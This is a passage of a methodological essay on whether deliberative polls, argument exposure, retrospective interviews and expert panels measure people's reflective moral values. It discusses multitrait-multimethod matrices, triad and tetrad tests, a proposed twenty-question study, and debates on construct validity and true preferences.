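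The ratio of what people said they would pay to what their behaviour implied averaged 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96), and the median was 0.75. When each study counted equally, however many comparisons it contained, the average was 0.92 and the median was 0.94. Most ratios lay between 0.25 and 1.25, about 5 per cent were above 2, and a few were around 10. So people seem to say they would pay slightly less, on average, than their behaviour implies, but in any particular study the two figures could differ by a factor of two or more.

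Even the average ratio depends on which value is divided by the other. When Carson and colleagues inverted their ratios, dividing inferred values by stated ones, the average was 5.67, which makes the inferred values look more than five times as large as the stated ones. This can happen because inverting a small ratio produces a large one that pulls up the average. For example, ratios of 0.1 and 1.5 average 0.8, but their inverses, 10 and 0.67, average 5.3. The medians are more consistent, at 0.75 for stated over inferred values and 1.34 for inferred over stated.

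Researchers' choices had a large effect too. One study, designed to show how much results depend on an analyst's judgment, supplied four of the ten largest ratios and seven of the ten smallest. Measures based on different types of behaviour also disagreed with one another. After Carson and colleagues removed the most extreme ratios, stated values were about 20 per cent below estimates from trips to a single site and almost 40 per cent below estimates from house prices and similar data.

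The two methods also ranked goods in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the ordinary correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.60 when Carson and colleagues lowered the cutoff for included values from $1,000 to $500. Any two sensible methods will give a higher value for escaping an earthquake zone than for a day's fishing, so including both makes the methods look closer than they are on goods of similar value. A comparison of measures of reflective values could get a high correlation in the same way, by including a question with an obvious answer, such as whether it is wrong to torture kittens.

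Economists once assumed that values inferred from behaviour were correct and used them to judge the accuracy of stated values. Carson and colleagues explain that this changed as researchers realised how much the inferred values depended on assumptions, such as the value of an hour's travel. They therefore treat the comparison as a test of convergent validity and conclude that the correlations support both methods. They also argue that the ratios give no reason to halve stated values, as some economists had proposed.

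Both methods measure what people want given what they know now. Carson and colleagues mention that people who use a lake may be unaware of an invisible toxin that researchers know about. Anglers there might say a day's fishing is worth $40 and spend about $40 to get it. The two methods would then give almost the same value, but neither would measure what the anglers would want if they knew about the toxin.

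## How should a study comparing the methods be designed and read?

A correlation of 0.5 between two methods is hard to interpret without other correlations to compare it with. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a table for making those comparisons. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and write down the correlation between every pair of scores. They then apply four criteria:

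1. When two methods measure the same trait, their scores should correlate clearly above zero, and highly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between either score and a different trait measured by the other method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

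Real tests often fail. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure both. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test of courtesy. Children probably gave classmates they liked high marks for everything.

### Reading a small matrix

Suppose 300 people answer the same questions on paper at a deliberative poll, on a screen in an argument-exposure study and aloud in a retrospective interview. They rate how wrong it is to eat factory-farmed meat (their "view") and say which of several unlikely virtues they have, such as never having told a lie. The number of virtues they claim is a rough measure of social desirability ("pleasing").

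| | Poll: view | Poll: pleasing | Arguments: view | Arguments: pleasing | Interview: view | Interview: pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll: view | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Poll: pleasing | 0.30 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Arguments: view | 0.50 | 0.08 | (0.80) | | | |
| Arguments: pleasing | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.17 | (0.75) | | |
| Interview: view | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | (0.75) | |
| Interview: pleasing | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.49 | (0.70) |

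The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely scores agree when researchers repeat the same measurement. For views, they are 0.85 in the poll, 0.80 in the argument-exposure study and 0.75 in the interview. For pleasing, they are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, in the same order. None is low enough to cause much trouble.

People's views in the poll correlate at 0.50 with their views after reading arguments and at 0.46 with their views in the interview. Their views after reading arguments correlate at 0.39 with their views in the interview. For pleasing, the same three correlations are 0.56, 0.52 and 0.46. All six are well above zero, so both traits meet the first criterion.

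The second criterion concerns different traits measured by different methods. Views in the poll correlate at 0.18 with pleasing in the argument-exposure study and at 0.16 with pleasing in the interview. Views in the argument-exposure study correlate at 0.08 with pleasing in the poll and at 0.07 with pleasing in the interview. Views in the interview correlate more strongly, at 0.36 with pleasing in the poll and at 0.32 with pleasing in the argument-exposure study. The matrix still meets the criterion, but only narrowly where 0.39 has to exceed 0.32.

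Finally, views correlate with pleasing at 0.30 within the poll, 0.17 within the argument-exposure study and 0.49 within the interview. The interview's 0.49 is higher than the correlations between its measure of views and those of the other two methods (0.46 and 0.39), so the interview fails the third criterion. It is also slightly higher than one of the correlations for pleasing, 0.46. People who want to please seem to tell an interviewer that eating meat is wrong. A researcher who had measured only views would have seen correlations of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.39 and might have thought all three methods were working.

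Two traits are too few for the fourth criterion, because each comparison involves only one correlation, leaving no pattern to check. A third trait, such as deference to authority, would help. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* adds a fifth guideline, that the correlations between traits should have about the same average size within each method. Under that guideline, the spread from 0.17 to 0.49 would be a warning sign.

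If two methods share a source of error, all the correlations between them may rise, including those between different traits. Campbell and Fiske therefore think that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning two measures of a trait have more in common than their methods alone would produce. Even this comparison would not reveal the effect of a slanted briefing about meat, which could raise the correlation between views in the poll and views after reading arguments without affecting how many people claim never to have lied.

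### People or questions

The matrix requires every person to go through every method, and it leaves out the expert panel because a panel of ethicists doesn't produce scores for individual participants like Ruth. To include all four methods, researchers have to correlate results across questions instead of people. Each method gives each question one number, such as the percentage of participants who say "wrong". The poll might give 62 for factory farming, 35 for zoos and 48 for reading a partner's messages, while the panel gives 70, 30 and 55. With enough questions, researchers can correlate the two sets of numbers.

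A high correlation across questions means that two methods put the questions in much the same order. The methods could still disagree about individuals, for example if the poll changed one participant's mind but not another's, and the written arguments did the opposite. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level. It would be 1 even if the panel's figure were 20 percentage points above the poll's on every question, so researchers should also report the average gap in percentage points.

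The number of questions now limits how precise the correlation can be. With 20 questions, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 60 questions, the interval is from 0.28 to 0.67. Recruiting more people makes the estimate for each question more accurate, but it doesn't make up for having few questions.

Questions with obvious answers make methods look closer than they are, as the economists' comparisons showed. Using only questions on which the public splits evenly would make the methods look further apart than they are, because a narrow range of scores lowers correlations, as Campbell and Fiske point out. A reasonable compromise is to use questions on which between 20 and 80 per cent of people initially say "wrong".

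Researchers can build a multitrait-multimethod matrix by asking participants in each method, after they give their own view, to rate which answer to the question would make a better impression on other people. The average rating is the question's social desirability score. If the poll's results matched these scores better than the panel's results, that would be a reason to distrust the poll.

### Measuring shifts as well as levels

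Methods can give similar final percentages just because they start from the same public opinion, so researchers should also subtract baseline opinion from each result and compare the shifts. Each method should have its own baseline survey. Sharing one would save money, but its sampling errors would make the methods' shifts look alike.

Suppose the poll and the written arguments share a baseline survey but change nobody's mind, and every percentage has a random sampling error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the baseline is 4 points too low on zoos, that error adds 4 points to both methods' apparent shifts on zoos. Across all questions, the covariance between the two shifts is 3² = 9, and the variance of each shift is 3² + 3² = 18. The correlation is therefore 9/18, or 0.5, even though no opinions have changed. If each method has its own baseline sample, the expected correlation falls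 to zero.

Even when the two methods use separate samples, their shifts can agree because participants in both get tired and answer at random. If a fifth of participants in each method do this, a question that starts at 80 per cent falls to 74 and one that starts at 20 per cent rises to 26, so the two methods' shifts agree perfectly. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the shifts still correlate among questions that started at about the same level.

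An expert panel has no earlier answers to subtract, and the best substitute may be answers from people with similar backgrounds but degrees in unrelated subjects. The difference between the two groups will include any effect of who chooses to become an ethicist, so it shouldn't count as a shift caused by reflection.

### Estimating quality from three methods

If three methods measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, their correlations show how well each one measures it. Let T be the target, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the scores from the poll, the argument-exposure study and the retrospective measure. We rescale everything to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The one-factor model is

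xᵢ = λᵢT + eᵢ.

The loading λᵢ is the method's correlation with the target, and eᵢ is its error. We assume that the errors are unrelated to T and to each other. The only thing that x₁ and x₂ have in common is then T, so their correlation is

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂.

Likewise, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃. Multiplying the two correlations that involve method 1 and dividing by the third gives

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂ × λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = λ₁².

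Suppose the correlations are r₁₂ = 0.48, r₁₃ = 0.40 and r₂₃ = 0.30. Then λ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the poll's loading is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.6 for argument exposure and 0.5 for the retrospective measure.

Now suppose the poll and the argument-exposure study used the same briefing, and its slant raised r₁₂ to 0.60. The other two correlations stayed the same.

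| | Poll | Argument exposure | Retrospective measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading without shared error | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Estimate with shared error | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The estimates are too high for the two biased methods and too low for the independent one. A correlation of only 0.25 between the errors of the two biased methods would be enough to cause this. The estimates preserve the ratio between those two methods, since 0.89/0.67 equals 0.80/0.60 apart from rounding, so we could still tell that the poll is better than the written arguments. But we would underrate the interviews compared with both.

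Nutrition researchers use the same calculation, called the method of triads, because nobody knows exactly what people eat. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire* reports correlations for folate of 0.48 between blood samples and people's recall of the previous day's food, 0.45 between blood samples and a questionnaire, and 0.49 between the questionnaire and recall. These correlations give estimated loadings of 0.66 for blood samples, 0.72 for recall and 0.68 for the questionnaire.

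*Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* explains that blood samples were included because questionnaires and recall both depend on what people say about themselves, so they tend to share errors and can make each other look too accurate. All four proxies for reflective values also depend on what people say, and there is no equivalent of a blood test to add.

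Weather researchers have the same difficulty when measuring wind. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares two satellite-based methods with weather balloons. Both satellite methods follow the same clouds and moisture, so they share an error, and the calculation attributes that error to the balloons. The estimated balloon errors, between 3.7 and 4.9 metres per second, are much larger than the instruments' known errors. The researchers treat them as an upper limit because they can't work out from three measurements how much error the satellite methods share. They also leave out a weather reconstruction because it already incorporates satellite and balloon data. An expert panel that had studied the poll's results would be a poor addition to a comparison for the same reason.

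Three correlations are never enough to show that such an error exists. They give three equations for three unknown loadings, so if the correlations are positive, there is always a solution that fits perfectly. Occasionally that solution is impossible. For example, correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25 would give the first method a loading of about 1.1, but a loading here is a correlation and can't exceed 1. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* lists such results among the problems with the method of triads. With only 20 questions, chance alone could easily produce an impossible solution.

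### Testing the model with four methods

Four methods have six correlations but only four loadings, which leaves something to test. If the model is right, then

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃,

because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, trace this idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who used it in the early twentieth century to argue that a single general factor lies behind all intellectual activities.

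If the expert panel is method 4 and has a loading of 0.7, its correlations with the poll, argument exposure and the retrospective measure are 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35. Without shared error, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ all equal 0.168. If the slanted briefing raises r₁₂ to 0.60, r₁₂r₃₄ rises to 0.21 and the other two don't change. This difference indicates shared error, but error shared by the retrospective measure and the panel could also have raised r₁₂r₃₄, so we would need other evidence to decide which pair is at fault.

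The test would not detect an error that affects all four methods in proportion to their loadings. For example, if all four measured only which views educated people currently find respectable, the products would be equal and the model would fit, but the common factor would be respectability among educated people.

Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012) point out in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* that the test also passes if three methods measure one thing and the fourth measures another. Suppose the poll, argument exposure and the retrospective measure measure only the wish to please, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The panel measures reflective values, with a loading of 0.9, and the two underlying variables correlate at 0.5. The panel's correlations with the other methods are then 0.36, 0.27 and 0.225, and the test passes because each product is 0.108. A researcher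 who trusted the model would give the panel a loading of 0.45 and conclude that it was the worst of the four methods, although it was the only one that measured reflective values.

Measuring the wish to please separately would expose this mistake. In the small matrix above, views correlate at 0.50 between the poll and the written arguments, and pleasing correlates at 0.56, so the product is 0.28. If views and pleasing were the same thing, the two correlations between views in one method and pleasing in the other should have about the same product. Those correlations are 0.18 and 0.08, and their product is 0.014. But researchers can rule out an explanation this way only if they thought to measure it.

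The test can also go wrong when scores don't rise in a straight line with the target. Ying and colleagues show that the products can then differ even when the errors are unrelated, and that the test can miss real violations. This is likely to be a problem for percentages near 0 or 100, which have little room to move. Ying and colleagues' more flexible test supported a single factor, which they interpret as honesty, behind people's attitudes to four kinds of dishonest behaviour in the World Values Survey. But the result might be similar if people differed only in their willingness to admit tolerating dishonesty.

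A rough calculation suggests that researchers would need several hundred questions, and perhaps more than a thousand, to reliably tell a product of 0.21 from one of 0.168. A study with 20 questions will usually pass whether or not two methods share an error of this size, so a pass would be very weak evidence that they don't.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, warn that a well-fitting factor may not cause changes in the scores or have the effects that researchers attribute to it. If a treatment acts only through the common factor, it should change each measure in proportion to that measure's loading on the factor. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied this idea to the relationship between scores on a five-question life satisfaction scale and later deaths, and found strong evidence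 that a single underlying factor could not account for it.

Researchers using our four methods could randomly assign half of the participants to answer in public and the other half in secret. Being watched shouldn't by itself change people's reflective values. If public answers still moved towards the better-looking option by 0.40 standard deviations in the poll, 0.30 for argument exposure, 0.25 for the retrospective measure and 0.35 for the panel, the changes would match the loadings exactly. The common factor would then look more like the wish to make a good impression than like reflective values.

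### Correcting for noise

Random noise makes methods look less alike than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two methods correlate at 0.48 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, the corrected correlation is

0.48 / √(0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.69.

Researchers could estimate the poll's reliability across questions by randomly dividing its participants into halves and correlating the two sets of percentages. If the halves correlate at 0.6, a standard formula gives 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75 for the full sample. Using this figure to correct the correlation between methods removes the effect of sampling noise, but not of a slant in the briefing, which both halves read. A second poll with a different briefing would probably agree less well with the first and give a lower reliability. Researchers should also report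 the uncorrected correlation, because a low estimate of reliability can make a weak correlation look strong after correction, or push it above 1.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* recommends measuring each trait with several questions and using a statistical model to remove the noise before applying the criteria, and illustrates this with data on 18,047 people. It also reports that the most complete factor models of these matrices often fail to produce usable estimates, even on simulated data designed to fit them. With 20 questions and four methods, simple comparisons between correlations are safer. The four-method test needs no correction for noise, because unreliability lowers all three products by the same proportion.

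### Keeping the methods apart

When one person goes through several methods, the earlier ones can affect the later ones. If Ruth attends a deliberative poll in March and reads arguments in April, her answer in April will partly reflect what she heard in March. She may also remember her previous answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Either effect would raise the correlation between the methods.

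Campbell and Fiske give an example of this from a study in which clinical psychologists' personalities were rated by staff, by teammates and by the psychologists themselves. Staff and teammates agreed most. For assertiveness, their ratings correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.48 between staff and self-ratings and 0.46 between teammates and self-ratings. But the staff had been able to look at the teammates' ratings before making their own. Campbell and Fiske also mention other reasons for the agreement, such as that both groups were judging from the outside.

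Comparing results across questions avoids most of this problem, because different people can take part in each method. Researchers should recruit people willing to do any of the tasks, then randomly assign them to the poll, the argument-exposure study or a baseline survey. Otherwise the poll will attract people who have a weekend free, and some of the difference between the methods' results will come from who took part. Some people will still drop out after learning their assignment, so researchers should report how many did and how their initial answers differed from everyone else's.

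Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend thirty years as ethicists. They can select participants for the retrospective measure at random, but they can't randomly assign whose views will change over the following years.

If researchers also want to compare the same person's answers under two methods, they could have a small separate group do both in random order. Suppose that after reading arguments, 45 per cent of the people who did this first say "wrong", compared with 55 per cent of those who attended the poll first. The ten-point difference is the carry-over effect. Only the answers from each person's first method are free of carry-over.

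### Deciding in advance what counts as agreement

A researcher who sees the results before choosing a threshold can describe almost any correlation as encouraging. In the food questionnaire study, the conclusion about sodium depended heavily on the threshold. The questionnaire correlated with a biological measure at only 0.12, but its estimated loading was 0.46, above the accepted threshold of 0.4.

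Thresholds should allow for three results: agreement, disagreement and not enough evidence. For instance, researchers could say that two methods agree about shifts if the whole 95 per cent interval for their correlation is above 0.2, and disagree if the whole interval is below 0.5. If a very precise study put the whole interval between 0.2 and 0.5, they would report only partial agreement. With 20 questions, agreement requires an observed correlation of at least 0.59 and disagreement requires one below 0.07, so anything in between is inconclusive. With 60 questions, the inconclusive range shrinks to between 0.28 and 0.43.

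For a single question such as factory farming, the threshold has to be a gap in percentage points. Researchers might decide that a gap of up to 10 points wouldn't matter for any use they have in mind. They would then report agreement only if the whole 90 per cent interval for the gap was between −10 and 10 points. The observed gap could then be at most 2.5 points with 240 people in each method, or 5.7 points with 720.

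### A protocol for twenty questions

The study begins with a list of perhaps 60 moral questions, suggested by people with very different politics and religious views. Each asks whether something is wrong, not whether the government should ban it. Besides factory farming, the list might include keeping elephants in zoos, reading a partner's messages, buying clothes made in sweatshops, leaving everything to one child, helping a dying parent to end their life, and breaking a promise to someone who has since died. The organisers run a short survey, remove the questions with lopsided answers, and choose 19 of the rest at random to go with factory farming. They make sure that answering "wrong" makes people look good on some questions and bad on others.

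In the first year, 1,500 people answer all 20 questions and say which reasons for changing their minds they would accept as good ones. Three years later, the organisers contact them again. If half reply, 750 people answer the questions again, see their original answers, and say which of the two they now think is better considered. The retrospective result is the percentage whose preferred answer is "wrong". The organisers run the other three methods in the same year as this follow-up, so that news events affect all four at about the same time.

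| Method | Participants | Answers per question | Separate baseline sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 1,680 members of the public, in 14 online weekends of 120 | 720 for factory farming and the three questions grouped with it, 240 for the other 16 | 480 members of the public |
| Argument exposure | 1,680 members of the public, working alone | 720 for factory farming and the three questions grouped with it, 240 for the other 16 | 480 members of the public |
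| Retrospective measure | 750 of the original 1,500 | 750 | 480 members of the public |
| Expert panel | Specialists in each question | 60, or 180 for factory farming | 480 graduates in unrelated subjects |

The poll divides the questions into five sets of four, and each participant discusses one set. The set that includes factory farming gets six weekends, and each of the other sets gets two. The argument-exposure study divides its participants among the same sets in the same proportions. The questions in a set should be as unrelated as possible, because a discussion of broiler chickens could easily affect what people say about elephants. Everyone answers by secret ballot and then rates which answer would make a better impression. The experts answer before anyone publishes the other results.

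Two teams with opposing outlooks each write a briefing for every question and run half the weekends and half the argument-exposure sessions. Before they start, each team records which answer it favours. The organisers compare the poll run by one team with the argument-exposure study run by the other, so that a shared briefing can't explain any agreement. They also measure how far each team's participants end up favouring that team's answer. With 120 participants per team for each question, averaging over 20 questions would estimate this slant with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, provided that results don't vary much between weekends. This is a much more sensitive check for biased materials than the four-method test.

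The organisers publish the questions, thresholds and analysis plan before they invite any participants. They will report final levels, shifts, average gaps and correlations with social desirability for every pair of methods. They also state in advance what they would conclude from each pattern of disagreement.

A pilot on four questions should come first, because the study depends on how much opinions move. With these numbers, the measured shift on a typical question in the poll has a standard error of about 4 points. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the reliability of the measured shifts is about 0.86. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, reliability falls to 0.62, and the organisers would need two and a half times as many people in the poll and its baseline sample to raise it to 0.8.

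## Can statistical agreement validate a measure of something evaluative?

Suppose all four methods in the twenty-question study put the questions in nearly the same order, and the organisers find no sign that participants were trying to make a good impression. A critic could accept these results and still doubt that the study measured reflective values, because the definition requires "adequate" information, argument and thought, and no correlation can show how much of each is adequate. Philosophers have raised a similar doubt about questionnaires on well-being, because saying that someone's life is going well is a value judgment as well as a description.

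Psychologists usually check these questionnaires by construct validation, which tests whether the scores behave as other knowledge suggests they should. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, describe the usual steps. Researchers define what they want to measure, write questions about it and collect answers. They then use factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. Finally, they compare the scores with other evidence. For the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale, a single factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active and how keen to keep learning they were.

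Alexandrova and Haybron have no objection in theory to letting a definition, a set of answers and some background knowledge support one another, even if none of them is certain. Philosophers describe the measurement of temperature in much the same way, saying that scientists used rough ideas about heat to build thermometers and then used the thermometers to improve the ideas. Alexandrova and Haybron object that, in practice, researchers concentrate on the statistics and neglect the question of what well-being is.

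Their most detailed example is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, which researchers often use to measure the emotional side of well-being. People rate themselves on 20 items, such as enthusiastic, interested, strong, alert, proud and attentive. Joy, cheerfulness, sadness and peace of mind are not on the list. The developers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words to one that gave much the same results as a longer list would.

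All 20 items passed the standard tests, but the score roughly counts how many of the surviving words apply to a person. If English has no common word for a feeling that matters a great deal, that feeling never gets onto the original list. A word such as "attentive" can be included because of its distinctive correlations, although being attentive probably matters less to a good life than joy does. Alexandrova and Haybron answer the objection that PANAS measures only mood by arguing that researchers often use such scales as rough measures of how well people's lives are going. They accept that PANAS may still be a reasonable measure, and they have not tried to document how common the problem is.

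Researchers could make the same mistake with reflective values. Suppose they began with 200 moral questions, applied all four methods to each, and kept the 20 on which the methods agreed best. The correlations would be high, but the final list might leave out questions about meat because the methods had disagreed on them. The twenty-question study avoids this by fixing its list before anyone compares the methods.

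Alexandrova and Haybron also doubt that researchers can recognise a valid measure by checking whether its correlations look plausible. Some researchers prefer questions about life satisfaction to questions about feelings because the answers correlate more strongly with factors such as income and good government. But an analysis of data from the same global survey found that feelings correlate more strongly with other factors, such as having friends to count on and learning something new. The correlations a good measure should show depend on what well-being is. Similarly, a supporter of deliberative polls could say that a measure of reflective values should agree with people who have studied the arguments, while a supporter of retrospective interviews could say it should agree with people who have lived both ways.

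Alexandrova and Haybron propose also testing for "normative validity", which means asking whether a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. For reflective values, the important thing is presumably that people have heard the relevant reasons and had a chance to weigh them. A deliberative poll would therefore fail this test if its briefing left out the case for giving up meat, even if its results agreed with those of the other three methods.

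### When data can answer a sceptic

Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, ask whether construct validation can persuade someone who doubts that questionnaires measure well-being at all. They conclude that it can, but only if she is willing to let data change her view of what well-being is.

They imagine two scales for university students. The first comes from the theory that students do well when they develop their talents and powers of reflection, so it asks about self-discovery. The theory predicts that high scorers will spend the most time with other students, but they spend less, and they are no less prone to depression or anxiety. The second scale comes from the theory that well-being is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and its scores fit better with life satisfaction, income and social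 life. By the logic of construct validation, researchers have a reason to prefer the second theory.

A philosopher who thinks a good life consists in developing one's talents probably wouldn't be persuaded. She would say the second scale measures pleasure, not well-being. Lange and Grünbaum call her position methodological non-naturalism, the view that philosophers should decide what well-being is by argument and counter-example, and that survey data can't overrule them. Construct validation can't reassure her, because passing the test supports a theory only if failing it would have counted against the theory, and she thinks it wouldn't have.

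Lange and Grünbaum consider two replies to the sceptic. The first is that researchers may use data to revise narrower theories of well-being, such as theories of what is good for children, but not general ones. The second is that sciences progress by adjusting theories and instruments to each other, as happened with temperature. Lange and Grünbaum think both replies assume what the sceptic denies, since she regards what is good for children as a philosophical question too, and doesn't think well-being is like temperature.

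*A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) had already objected to the comparison with temperature, on the grounds that calling something well-being implies that it is worth having. It also argues that researchers can fit philosophical theories and data together in many ways and have no agreed method for choosing among them. But the sceptic's position has a problem too. Philosophers disagree about well-being, and if data can't help settle the disagreement, Lange and Grünbaum see no way for governments to justify relying on any measure of it.

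Reflective values leave more room for compromise because data can test part of their definition. What Ruth would say after hearing ten arguments from each side and thinking for a month is a factual question, even for a philosopher who believes facts can't settle ethics. Whether a month and twenty arguments are adequate is partly an evaluative question. Agreement between methods can support an answer to the factual question, and the sceptic can accept that answer while still disputing whether that much reflection is adequate.

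Researchers run into trouble if they use agreement between methods to decide what counts as adequate reflection. Suppose people's answers after a weekend agree with every other method, and their answers after a month agree with none. If the researchers concluded that a weekend is enough, they would be choosing their standard because it gave the results they wanted. Data can legitimately change a standard in other ways. If people who had a month forgot most of the arguments before they answered, that would be a good reason to shorten the period, because nobody can weigh arguments they have forgotten.

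### Must the target cause the answers?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give agreement a smaller role in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations may be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. Towns with more churches tend to have more pubs, because both increase with population, but counting pubs doesn't measure the number of churches.

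On this account, researchers have to explain how the attribute produces the scores. Factor analysis doesn't do this. As Alexandrova and Haybron note, it summarises people's answers but doesn't explain what caused them. Borsboom and colleagues approve, for example, of a test in which children predict which way a balance will tip. Children at an early stage of development consider only the number of weights on each side, while older children also consider how far the weights are from the middle. Each way of thinking leads to its own pattern of right and wrong answers, so the child's stage of development explains the score.

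Reflective values might pass this test if they are dispositions people already have. If Ruth never spends a year reflecting, the conclusions she would have reached can't cause anything she says this weekend, but a disposition she has now might. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because of how its molecules hold together, and that structure helps cause the damage if somebody does. Ruth may similarly be disposed to call factory farming wrong once she has thought it through. That disposition would depend on things that already exist, such as her concern about suffering and her fondness for chicken, and these could affect her answers in a poll as well as after a year's thought.

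Researchers could look for this kind of cause by asking people how much an animal's pain matters, then giving a random half of them the facts about broiler chickens. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| | Say "wrong" without the facts | Say "wrong" after the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Think animal pain matters a lot | 45% | 70% |
| Think animal pain matters little | 20% | 22% |

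We would expect this pattern if people's existing concerns, combined with new facts, produced their answers. If both groups had risen by 15 points, pressure or a slanted presentation would be a better explanation. The researchers should also check that both groups believed the facts, because people who dislike farming may be more willing to believe bad news about it.

Even a good result would leave two difficulties. First, Ruth's answer after a weekend of reflection may depend on different features of her than her answer after a year would. Second, reflection may create the concern it seems to reveal. The philosopher C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a dead wire attached to a device that would make it live the moment anything touched it. Touching the wire would give you a shock, but the wire isn't live now. Similarly, if it took months on a farm to make Ruth care about birds, her view at the end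 would fit the definition of reflective values, but she would have no matching attribute today for a poll to measure.

The causal account also implies that a panel of ethicists can't be a valid measure of the public's reflective values, however high the correlation, because differences in what the public is disposed to think don't cause the ethicists' answers. The panel could still be a useful predictor, just as the number of pubs in a town helps to predict the number of churches.

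### The gut and the head

Someone could accept that Ruth has this disposition and still deny that it shows what she really values. Perhaps her quick answer on the phone was the honest one, and a year of argument would talk her out of it. Psychologists have studied the related question of where ordinary people think a person's true preference lies.

*The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults. In the first, according to *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*, about 1,200 participants read about people whose gut feelings favoured an action while their careful thought opposed it, or the reverse. Some actions were morally neutral, such as buying a sandwich, and others were bad, such as stealing one. Participants rated how much the person truly preferred to take the action, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference. The average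 was 3.44 when gut feelings favoured the action and 3.18 when careful thought did. Whether the action was bad made a much larger difference, with averages of 3.98 for neutral actions and 2.63 for bad ones.

Few people say they judge someone's true preference by what is good or right. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 200 people what best reveals a person's true preference in a decision about right and wrong. Fifty-six per cent chose gut instinct, 30 per cent chose careful thought, and 11.5 per cent chose whatever is good or right.

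A further experiment with 409 Americans used issues on which liberals and conservatives disagree. In one story, Sarah's gut feeling is not to believe in global warming, but when she thinks for a long time, she feels she should see it as a serious problem. Other participants read the same story with her gut feeling and her later view swapped. Participants read four such stories and said how the person in each should work out his or her true preference. The percentages are averages across the stories, and the remaining participants gave other answers.

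| Participants | Person's gut favours | Listen to the gut | Think for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Liberal option | 56% | 35% |
| Liberals | Conservative option | 35% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberal option | 32% | 59% |
| Conservatives | Conservative option | 62% | 31% |

Each side tended to trust whichever process led to its own view. The researchers suggest that people assume everyone's true self is good, and judge what is good by their own morality. To test this, they described someone torn over abortion to about 800 people, presenting the person as either good or bad deep down. Participants placed the good person's true preference closer to their own view. They were also more likely to think the good person had a true preference at all (66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the bad person).

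People seem to connect intuition with authenticity in some decisions. *Deciding to be Authentic* proposes that this is why they recommend relying on intuition for certain choices, and reports support from two preregistered experiments. The journal version, *Deciding to be authentic* (2022), reports that the effects go beyond those of other influences, such as how complex a choice is or how reliable people expect intuition to be. So some participants might leave a deliberative poll thinking their new opinion was sensible but not really theirs.

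Wishing to be rid of a desire may not be what makes it seem foreign to a person either. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, discusses Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. The experiments on gut and head suggest that this is because most people think taking heroin is bad. Knobe disagrees with the more obvious explanation, that it is because Sandra rejects the craving on reflection.

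These experiments tell us something about the people who judge what someone truly prefers, but not whether true preferences lie in intuition or reasoning. Researchers make such judgments too. A researcher who thinks factory farming is wrong may regard Ruth's year of reflection as self-discovery if it leads her to agree, and as rationalisation if it doesn't. The experiments also make it less useful to ask Ruth whether a change of mind has brought her closer to what she really values. If she now thinks that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, she will probably say yes for that reason alone.

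As a precaution, researchers could ask people to judge the process before they know its result. For example, they could describe a deliberative poll to meat-eaters and vegetarians without giving its results, and ask whether they would accept its conclusion as their considered view. The participants in these experiments were American, so the question is worth repeating in places where people may trust reason more.

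### If a fair process settles the matter

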